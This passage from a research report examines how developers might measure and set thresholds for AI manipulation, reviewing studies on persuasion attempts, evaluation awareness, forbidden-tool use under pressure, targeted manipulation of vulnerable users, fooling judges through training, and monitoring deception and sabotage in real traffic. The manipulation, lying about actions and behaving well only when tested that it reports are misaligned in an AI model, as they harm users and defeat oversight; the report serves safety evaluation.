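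The researchers also built a harder set from up to 100 replies per cue, all flagged by an earlier version of the judge. This set included many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply, and the judge's accuracy against their labels fell to 57.3%, with a precision of 69.9%.

Finally, they asked experts to label a small sample of the hard cases. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the ordinary labellers. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable and more conservative idea of the cues than laypeople have. They may be right, but 0.15 is still very low. People do not agree about what counts as manipulation in borderline replies, so there is no firm standard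 for the judge to meet.

How much this matters depends on how common borderline replies are. Most replies in ordinary use are probably easy to classify, in which case the 57.3% badly overstates the judge's errors there. But false alarms become important when real manipulation is rare. If the figures for the clear examples pool all eight cues, the judge wrongly flagged nearly 5% of the clear negatives. The rate in helpful conversations must be lower, since the judge flagged only 1.9% of those replies in total, but anywhere from none to nearly all of that 1.9% could be false alarms.

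A developer could fix part of this problem by having people review the flagged replies. At a rate of 1.9%, they would have to read 190 replies out of 10,000, which is manageable. Reviewers would remove the clear mistakes but still disagree about borderline cases, so the developer would have to write down in advance how to settle those cases.

### More cues, but not reliably more influence

Telling Gemini to use cues made it use them more than three times as often, but had a much smaller effect on people's beliefs. The table shows how many people switched sides, among those who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

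| Subject | Explicit condition | Goal-only condition | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The difference between 49% and 46% in public policy, the only subject with a cue count, could easily be due to chance. The researchers compared the explicit and goal-only conditions on four outcomes in each of the three subjects. Only three of these twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, one in finance and two in health.

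All three significant differences favoured the explicit condition, and its results were at least slightly higher in the other nine comparisons too, so an order to manipulate may well have a modest effect that is hard to detect. The experiment varied Gemini's whole set of instructions, so it can't isolate the effect of the cues themselves.

Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or raised doubts about other sources of information. These correlations are weak evidence of cause and effect, because the model may have used fear and guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. But fear and guilt were among the most common cues, so a single count of all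 cues gives a lot of weight to tactics that may not work.

This is a serious problem for a trigger that uses frequency as a stand-in for harm. If a developer trains a model to stop appealing to guilt, and the model relies more on undermining the user's trust in other sources, its cue rate could fall while its influence rises.

The efficacy test measures influence directly, but it can't distinguish manipulation from good argument. A model that changed people's minds with accurate, relevant facts would score as highly as one that changed them through fear, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The results also depend on what the model is compared with. Gemini did relatively badly on health partly because the cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing. Participants also found Gemini repetitive on health and thought it less knowledgeable,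 possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions.

Manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, so the process harm described in section 1 is a good reply to the claim that only influence matters. Someone who sees through a false deadline has still had to deal with an adviser that tried to rush them. Akbulut and colleagues add a practical reason to measure attempts: a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release much more reliably than its eventual consequences.

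This reply justifies counting cues and trying to reduce them, but it doesn't show that a high count warrants the kind of safeguard that frontier frameworks reserve for severe harm. To justify such a safeguard, a developer would need evidence that the manipulation attempts succeed or that they indicate a worse problem with the model.

### Does the tendency carry over from one task to another?

A developer can test only a few kinds of conversation, so a trigger would be much more useful if a model that manipulates people in one setting also did so in others. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) looked for such a pattern and found almost none. They presented their paper, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference.

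They tested six models: GPT-5.5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The main comparison covered five tasks. In a bargaining game, a model could claim more of a shared pot by overstating how much it valued the pot. In a debate, it argued for a false claim before a panel of AI jurors. In a village game, it could take from a common fund without contributing. As a seller, it answered a buyer's factual questions about a sometimes defective product. As a committee member, it had a secret tie to one of the candidates.

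For each task, Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how much they manipulated when their instructions permitted it. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average over the ten pairs of tasks was 0.055. The correlation between debate and sales was −0.54, and the model that manipulated most in debate manipulated least as a seller. The highest correlation was 0.52, between bargaining and the village game.

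The low correlations between tasks are a reason not to generalise from a single test, but they are weaker evidence that models have no general tendency to manipulate. With only six models, a correlation between two tasks has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none of the ten came close. In addition, the debate task measured efficacy, or how far the jurors changed their minds, whereas the other tasks measured what the model did. Leaving debate out raises the average correlation to about 0.26, which is still low but compatible with a moderate general tendency.

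The rankings also depend on the instructions. In the bargaining game, Zaman and colleagues found that every model stopped overstating its valuation when told not to manipulate. With no instruction about manipulation, Llama overstated in 1% of games, Claude in 6% and Gemini in 47%. When manipulation was permitted, Claude had the lowest rate, at 30%, and Llama's rose to 39%. A test that permits manipulation can therefore rank models differently from one that doesn't mention it, and the second is closer to ordinary use.

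Test designers also have to give the model a reason to manipulate. In the sales task, product quality affected the models' honesty more than the wording of their instructions did. A seller with a good product can tell the truth and still make the sale, so a developer that tested only good products would find little dishonesty. In bargaining and the village game, instructions and penalties mattered more. The researchers suggest the difference depends on whether a model is misrepresenting facts or its own future actions. They correctly predicted the pattern in a sixth task before running it, although the overall difference between the two groups of tasks was not statistically significant.

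Akbulut and colleagues found similar variation in how people respond. Influence on one topic poorly predicted influence on another, and participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In Google DeepMind's summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) adds that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

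### Testing whether a model will try

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, from Kowal, Timm and colleagues' *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), measures only whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it influences anyone. It covers 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories, ranging from harmless matters of taste to conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and serious crimes such as human trafficking.

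The researchers instruct the model to persuade a simulated user, played by a second model, of a statement the user initially disagrees with. A third model then classifies whether each of the first model's messages is an attempt to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the automated classification matched their majority view 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66, usually described as substantial.

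That is much better than the agreement on borderline cues, probably because it is easier to recognise an attempt to persuade than to decide whether it is manipulative. Kowal and colleagues also tried to grade how hard a model was trying to persuade. The classifier separated attempts from non-attempts reasonably well, but it was nearly useless at grading effort on a 100-point scale. A threshold based on this method would have to count attempts and ignore their strength.

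The test revealed a gap in the models' safety training. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with seriously harmful acts, but when told to persuade someone else to commit the same acts, it tried in 59 cases. The test is limited as a measure of misalignment, though, because it measures whether a model obeys an instruction to persuade. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model might build trust over time or quietly sabotage someone's decisions without being told to, and they call for separate tests of that behaviour.

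*Cui bono: ChatGPT 4o shows non deceptive strategic persuasion* measures the direction of a model's persuasion by counting how often ChatGPT-4o argued for the option that favoured AI over safety in twenty scenarios about AI safety research. It also compares scenarios presented as tests with those presented as real use. The model is old, but the adapted design is closer to what a misalignment trigger needs, because it measures whose interests the advice serves.

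A full run of the test takes about ten minutes on a commercial model, and anyone can use the public version, the UK AI Security Institute's *APE*. FAR.AI, the research organisation that led the work, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that newer versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude made far fewer harmful attempts after it shared its results with their developers.

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the most harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, up from 35% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate also varied with the reasoning setting and the prompt. It was about 90% on the low reasoning setting and about 25% on the high one, and removing two sentences from the prompt lowered the rate to 75%.

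So developers can reduce this behaviour almost to nothing and then lose that progress in the next release, which makes a strong case for testing each new model. But changing one setting can move a single model's rate from 25% to 90%, so a published figure means little unless the developer also describes exactly how it ran the test.

### What developers test for themselves

Anthropic took a different approach in 2024 when it tested a model for the human decision sabotage described in section 1. The testers told the model to push people towards the wrong option, then recorded what people decided and whether they became suspicious. A cue count misses this suspicion, which matters because a model that sways people unnoticed is more dangerous than one that makes them suspicious while swaying them. But because the testers told the model to mislead people, the experiment measured its ability to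 do so and could not show how often it would do so on its own.

Anthropic's more recent manipulation tests also measure capability. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model published in September, describes two tiers of harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships and exploit people's trust, and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

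Anthropic had a version of the model without safeguards run an influence campaign on simulated social media. The model scored within the range for Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model did so well that the test may no longer be informative, and because the targets were simulated. Both reasons are fair, and they show that capability tests for manipulation have their own problems, so a developer can't avoid the difficulty of measuring propensity by measuring capability instead.

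The same system card gives a good example of tracking a propensity over time. During training, Anthropic used an automated classifier that flagged only clear-cut cases where a model's final report contradicted what it had done. For a fair comparison, Anthropic applied the classifier to several models on the same tasks. It flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

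Lying about finished work is narrower than manipulation, and easier to detect because there is a record to check. But testing several generations of models on fixed tasks, with a strict definition, would suit manipulation too. Anthropic does not require any particular response to these rates.

### Three ways to set the threshold

A developer could set an absolute limit, react to a rise over the previous model, or set a separate limit for each high-stakes subject.

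An absolute limit is the easiest to understand and treats every model alike. A developer might allow cues in at most 2% of replies when the model's only instruction is to help. Gemini 3 Pro would have narrowly met that limit in the tests with simulated users. Zaman and colleagues used an absolute limit in their sixth task, in which a hidden instruction encouraged models to keep certain emails from the user. They predicted that the suppression rate would be at most 5% when the models' instructions forbade it, but Llama's was about 20%.

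Any limit on a model's rate of manipulation would be partly arbitrary, because no experiment has identified a rate at which manipulation becomes severely harmful. The limit would also apply only to a particular test, because Gemini's goal-only rate was 8.8% with real people and 22.3% with simulated ones. A limit below the judge's false-alarm rate would be meaningless without human review.

Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids some of these problems. If both models take the same test, many of the judge's errors affect them equally and largely cancel out. The developer also doesn't have to decide what rate is acceptable. But small increases can add up. If the rule allows increases of up to 25% and the rate rises by 20% with each release, the rate will double in four releases without setting off the trigger. The rule is also too lenient when the predecessor did badly. A successor to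 Gemini 3 Pro that attempted harmful persuasion half the time would count as a large improvement.

A fixed reference model would prevent both problems. The developer could compare each new model with the best of its earlier models, for example, and require a minimum difference so that noise did not set off the trigger. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos 5.1 would set off a trigger with no minimum, because its rate of 0.18% is slightly worse than the lowest earlier rate of 0.16%, even though it is less than a third of Opus 4.6's.

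The evidence best supports setting separate limits on manipulation for health, finance, politics and other sensitive subjects, because how often a model manipulates people in one setting, and with what effect, is a poor guide to either in another. An overall average can hide a serious problem in one subject. For example, if a model manipulates people in 2% of its replies about health and 0.1% of its other replies, and 5% of all its replies are about health, its overall rate is just under 0.2%.

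But this approach requires much more testing. Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge only on policy, so a developer would need new expert labels for each subject and perhaps for each country. More tests also mean more false alarms. If a developer runs nine independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 37%. The developer would have to set a stricter standard for raising an alarm on each test or repeat any test that raised one.

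The most workable rule would combine these approaches. The developer would set a limit on manipulation for each high-stakes subject, measure manipulation in conversations where nobody asked the model to persuade, and compare the result with a fixed earlier model on the same tasks. People would review the replies that the judge flagged. Experiments with human participants are too slow and expensive to run on every version, so the developer could reserve them for models that exceeded a limit or showed a clear increase.

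## How far can a low score be trusted?

A developer that followed such a rule would release a model once its results stayed under the limits. That makes sense only if the model treats real users as it treated the test users. A low score can mislead if the model manipulates too rarely for the test to catch it, manipulates only certain people, recognises the test, or has no reason to manipulate during it. Developers can also lower the score without changing the model's tendency to manipulate. Each of these problems has partial remedies, some much better than others.

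### Rare manipulation

Suppose a developer tests a model in n independent conversations and finds no manipulation. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

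p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

For 10,000 clean conversations, the limit is 0.03%. On a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 30,000 cases of manipulation daily. This test result is consistent with both that number and zero. Model B from section 1, which covertly steers users in one advice conversation in 10,000, would have a 37% chance of passing this test with no cases. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million clean conversations.

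The rule also assumes that the judge catches every case. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

Researchers have found ways to estimate rare behaviour from fewer samples. A prompt that nearly always gets a harmless reply may occasionally get a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful reply for each prompt in a small test, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts to the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. This works because the riskiest prompt's probability p, transformed as −log(−log p), rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes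 another method, which needs only 5% of the samples that plain repetition would take. It works for harmful replies and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one reply in ten passes the first level of severity, and one in ten of the replies that pass each level also passes the next, then one in 10,000 passes the fourth. The method can work with as few as 200 test runs, but it needs a graded measure of severity. Eshra and colleagues studied excessively long and repetitive replies, which a program can measure exactly. Manipulation has no comparable scale yet, and Kowal and colleagues' attempt to grade persuasion (section 3) had little success.

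Rare failures are probably less of a problem for manipulation than for weapons, where a single failure could be disastrous. The harm from misleading ordinary users mostly grows with the number of people affected, so a developer might reasonably accept a limit of 0.03%. Running more test conversations also reduces the uncertainty at a predictable cost, but only if they resemble real users' conversations.

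### Manipulation aimed at a few people

A model may manipulate some users and behave well with everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how a model could learn to do this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. The users discussed personal problems, booked tickets, asked for advice about risky choices, or talked about politics. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use by people who wanted encouragement and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through.

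In the therapy conversations, the researchers had only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It still identified these users when the notes did not describe them as gullible.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change in the trained model. When 2% of users were vulnerable, it scored no worse than the original model. Using a language model as a judge worked better when the harm was obvious, but the judge sometimes failed to recognise subtle steering. It also needed conversations like those used in training, which outside testers rarely have.

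These experiments used small models and simulated users, and the researchers chose ratings that rewarded manipulation. The results show that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but they are not evidence that any released model behaves this way.

The best reply is to test the model separately with vulnerable users. Suppose a model manipulates the vulnerable 2% of users in half of their conversations and never manipulates anyone else, so its overall rate is 1%. A random sample of 10,000 real conversations would include about 200 with vulnerable users and about 100 cases of manipulation. The developer would notice a problem, but the average would make it look mild. A test with 10,000 confident, independent simulated users would find nothing. If all 200 conversations with vulnerable users were clean, the rule of three would still put the upper limit on that group's rate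 at 1.5%. To set a lower limit, the developer would need many more of these users than a random sample includes. The developer would also have to guess what makes people vulnerable, and a model might learn to respond to cues that nobody had thought of.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It distorts the score only if the model then behaves differently, and researchers have measured the recognition much better than any resulting change in behaviour.

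In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The researchers treat these results as an upper bound on how well models detect tests unprompted, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

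Models also often recognise tests without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six models with publicly available weights and found in each a signal that separated tests from ordinary conversations better than chance. But when they gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no hint that it suspected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs did contain one. A developer therefore can't rule out evaluation awareness by searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested.

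Telling a model that the conversation is real doesn't solve the problem either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the rate of misalignment fell to 0%. Researchers then suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The same kind of intervention had a smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.6. According to passages of Anthropic's report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but changed little on other measures. Anthropic suggested that this may have an innocent explanation.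 Suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal.

Anthropic again found hints of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, with only modest effects on behaviour. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models, and another in which it changed how often models took covert actions. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

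Awareness of being tested can also raise a score. Li and colleagues point out that a model might misbehave because it knows nothing in a simulation has real consequences. This may be why Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues with simulated users than with real people, although the simulated users may also have behaved differently.

### Tests built from real conversations

A more promising remedy is to make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Two of the researchers behind the 2024 experiments on user feedback later joined OpenAI and helped develop one such test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start with ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI has removed identifying details. They cut each one off after a message from the user and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated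 grader checks the replies for misbehaviour. After release, they run the same grader on real traffic to see how well the test predicted the model's behaviour.

In these experiments, GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9% and 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

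The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users about the use of tools, and most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the true rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Its worst error was for a minor deception in which the model used its browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the true rate was 35.2. The team attributes most of that error to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

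This approach is well suited to testing for manipulation because it includes users with real problems, in roughly their true proportions. Its main weakness is that the new model writes only one reply, so the test can't show it gaining someone's trust over weeks. The sample also left out business customers and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

Outsiders can use a version of the method with public data. Forecasts made using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those made using recent private data.

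A test result can still be a fair guide to behaviour even if the model suspects a test, provided the task itself causes the suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that the same task would probably cause the same suspicion in real use. Suspicion is more of a problem when it comes from artificial features of the test, such as an implausible file system or a simulated user who writes like a chatbot.

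### Behaviour under pressure

A realistic test can still give a model no reason to misbehave. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) measured how much incentives affect misbehavior in 5,874 scenarios covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself or acquiring resources. None tests manipulation, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

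In each scenario, the model has a job to do and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and explain the damage it would cause. The safe tool always returns an error, and the error message makes clear that the model is not at fault. The model can keep trying, give up, or use the harmful tool.

The researchers then send up to 12 messages of increasing intensity, attributed to increasingly senior people. Depending on the scenario, the messages stress deadlines, financial losses, shrinking resources, threats to replace the model, offers of more power, or weaker oversight. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the harmful tool at any point. In another condition, the researchers give that tool a harmless-sounding name but keep the warnings.

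| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe. Under full pressure, Gemini uses the harmful tool more than six times as often as Claude. When researchers asked whether the tool was allowed, the models correctly identified it as forbidden in over 99% of cases.

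Part of the increase may come from repetition. A model under full pressure gets up to 13 rounds to give in, compared with one round without pressure, and the safe tool fails in every round. Still, some models switched tools immediately after a pressure message in over 90% of the cases where they misbehaved, which suggests the messages themselves had an effect.

A test of manipulation could apply the same idea with incentives that an adviser would face. The user might threaten to cancel a subscription, say they plan to ask someone else, or hesitate over a purchase that the model's instructions encourage. Zaman and colleagues' seller with a defective product, described in section 3, is a simple example. Developers should report the results at each level of pressure, because a rate measured under extreme pressure greatly overstates how often the model manipulates in ordinary use, and a rate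 measured without pressure may not show how quickly its behaviour changes as pressure increases.

### Training to the test

Once a manipulation score affects whether a company can release a model, the company has a strong incentive to lower it. Suppose a model manipulates people in a fraction m of its replies, and the judge detects a fraction d of those cases. Ignoring false alarms, the score is

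s = m × d.

Training that rewards a low s can reduce either m, the share of replies that manipulate people, or d, the share of those replies that the judge detects. If m is 10% and d is 90%, the score is 9%. After training, the model might still manipulate people in 8% of replies but mostly use tactics that the judge doesn't recognise, so that d falls to 10%. The score would then be 0.8%, a drop of more than nine-tenths, even though manipulation fell by only a fifth.

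Williams, Carroll and colleagues saw something similar in their 2024 experiments. When they used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk customers out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather. In another experiment, they mixed standard safety data into the training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, the model's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly changed, but its scores on the public safety tests improved.

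The same thing happens with tests of ability, where it is easier to detect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that when researchers modified the tasks in a benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell by 15.8 percentage points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell by 13.3. The original scores therefore probably reflected some familiarity with the test. A developer can cause this without cheating, by training on similar examples or choosing whichever version of a model scores best.

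Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse, because a model can learn to behave well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research used training to reduce o3's rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 tests. But changing a model's reasoning about whether it is being tested can also change how often it acts covertly, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

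Training on test results can still make a model safer if the test represents the harm well. OpenAI built tests from incidents involving a model that worked on long tasks, and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in real use. For manipulation, a developer could train on one set of conversations and keep a second set, with a different judge, for the release decision. An outside group could hold the second set and replace it regularly. If the score falls on the training set but not on the second set, the developer has probably trained the model to satisfy the first judge.

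### What high and low scores can establish

A high score can show that a model manipulates people under at least one set of conditions. A few transcripts are enough if human reviewers agree about them, even if the model behaves well elsewhere. The score doesn't show what causes the behaviour or how common it is in ordinary use, especially if the test applied heavy pressure. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* raises the possibility that some models misbehave in tests because they are playing the part they think researchers want. A high score is therefore a strong reason to investigate, and a strong reason to restrict the model if the behaviour also appears in realistic conversations.

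A low score can establish only an upper limit on how often a model manipulates, and only for the users, incentives and tactics that the test covered. Suppose a developer samples 10,000 real conversations, has the new model continue them, checks the replies with a judge that was not used in training, and finds no manipulation. If the model can't tell these conversations from live ones, the developer can fairly claim a rate below about 0.03% for replies in that kind of conversation. If the developer instead runs 10,000 conversations with one type of simulated user, the arithmetic is the same, but the claim covers little beyond that simulated user. Either result might justify a release without extra safeguards, depending on how much harm is at stake, but neither would justify dismissing later evidence that the model was manipulating real people.

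## Could monitoring real conversations supply the trigger?

A developer can avoid much of the guesswork in testing by counting how often a released model manipulates its users. Real users include vulnerable people whom testers might not think to simulate, and their conversations are less likely to look like tests to the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* favours monitoring over pre-release tests for many manipulation risks. Monitoring can measure manipulation well if it is fairly common and visible within one conversation, but it works much less well for rare manipulation and for steering that looks innocent in any single transcript.

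### How monitoring produces a rate

The developer first defines the behaviour it is looking for and gives the definition to an automated classifier, usually another language model, which flags conversations that fit. People then review a random sample to find out how often the classifier is wrong. The developer estimates the share of conversations that contain the behaviour and compares it with a threshold set in advance. Monitoring supplies only the evidence, which is one of the four parts of a trigger, and the developer still has to choose the indicator, the threshold and the response.

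Developers can use the same flags to respond to a single conversation, such as by warning the user or asking an employee to look at it, or to trigger action on the model based on the overall rate. An alarm about one conversation has to be right about that case, and quickly, but a rate only has to be right on average. The classifier can therefore make many mistakes when estimating a rate, as long as the developer knows roughly how many. The developer also needs to check only a random sample of conversations. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of a million will contain about 1,000 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6% if the classifier is accurate.

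OpenAI already has an alarm system that monitors all activity in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, including training runs, evaluations and use by customers, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Inside the company, the system gives each problem a priority and pages the security team for those with the highest. OpenAI tested its monitors by telling Astra to commit sabotage and hide it. A monitor with access to the full record, tuned to catch as much as possible, missed almost nothing, but the production system sometimes failed to assign the highest priority. A company can't page its security team for every faint suspicion, so some real cases will get a lower priority.

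This coverage suits agents that write code or operate software. It excludes conversations in which the model doesn't use a tool, such as when it answers someone who asks for advice about a divorce, though OpenAI may check such conversations in other ways.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

The most relevant study of ordinary conversations comes from Anthropic and two academic groups. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

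- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements over to Claude. In a severe case, the user does so systematically.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by having Claude script their messages to a partner. In a severe case, this covers many decisions in several areas of life.

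A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. In a check, the first step kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any measure. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every moderate case as severe could still meet it. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

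Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two severe categories appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one measure, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the chatbot.

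These rates do not measure manipulation. Two of the three measures depend heavily on what the user does, and someone can ask Claude to make every decision without Claude steering them. Reality distortion is closer to what a misalignment trigger needs, because its definition concerns the model's conduct. Even there, the most common problem was excessive agreement, and outright fabrication was rare. Claude emphatically told people who suspected surveillance that they were right, and the users built on each confirmation.

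The study also shows how hard it is to interpret a rising rate. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. A trigger that reacted to any increase would have gone off. But signs of vulnerability among users rose too, and the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings.

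A developer could tell these explanations apart by running the simulation described in section 4 with both the old and the new model. If the classifier flags the new model's replies more often, the new model is probably the cause, but if it flags both models' replies equally often, the users have probably changed.

### Deception in ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the rate of deception in production traffic rose from slightly above 1.6% for GPT-5 to 7.7% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 would have triggered a rule that compared each model's rate with its predecessor's.

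OpenAI's tests did not show the same improvement. When researchers removed the images from questions about images and demanded an answer in a strict format, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 89% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1. On a set of difficult or impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.2's rate of deception was 26%, up from 18% for GPT-5.1. These tests reveal real weaknesses, but a developer that relied on them alone might have concluded that the new model was more deceptive in general.

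OpenAI defines a reply as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. The monitor therefore examines the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before replying. The category covers lying about tool use, making up citations, claiming to work in the background, and sounding more confident than the reasoning justified. Most of these don't push the user towards any particular outcome, so the 1.6% can't be used as a rate of manipulation.

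OpenAI's more recent figures for GPT-6 Astra come from simulated coding work, in which Astra continued 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. A monitor graded the severity of each problem from 0 to 4. Level 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. Level 4 means the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) at 3 or higher, compared with 73 (0.135%) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave neither model a 4, a rating it had previously given only by mistake or in artificial tests.

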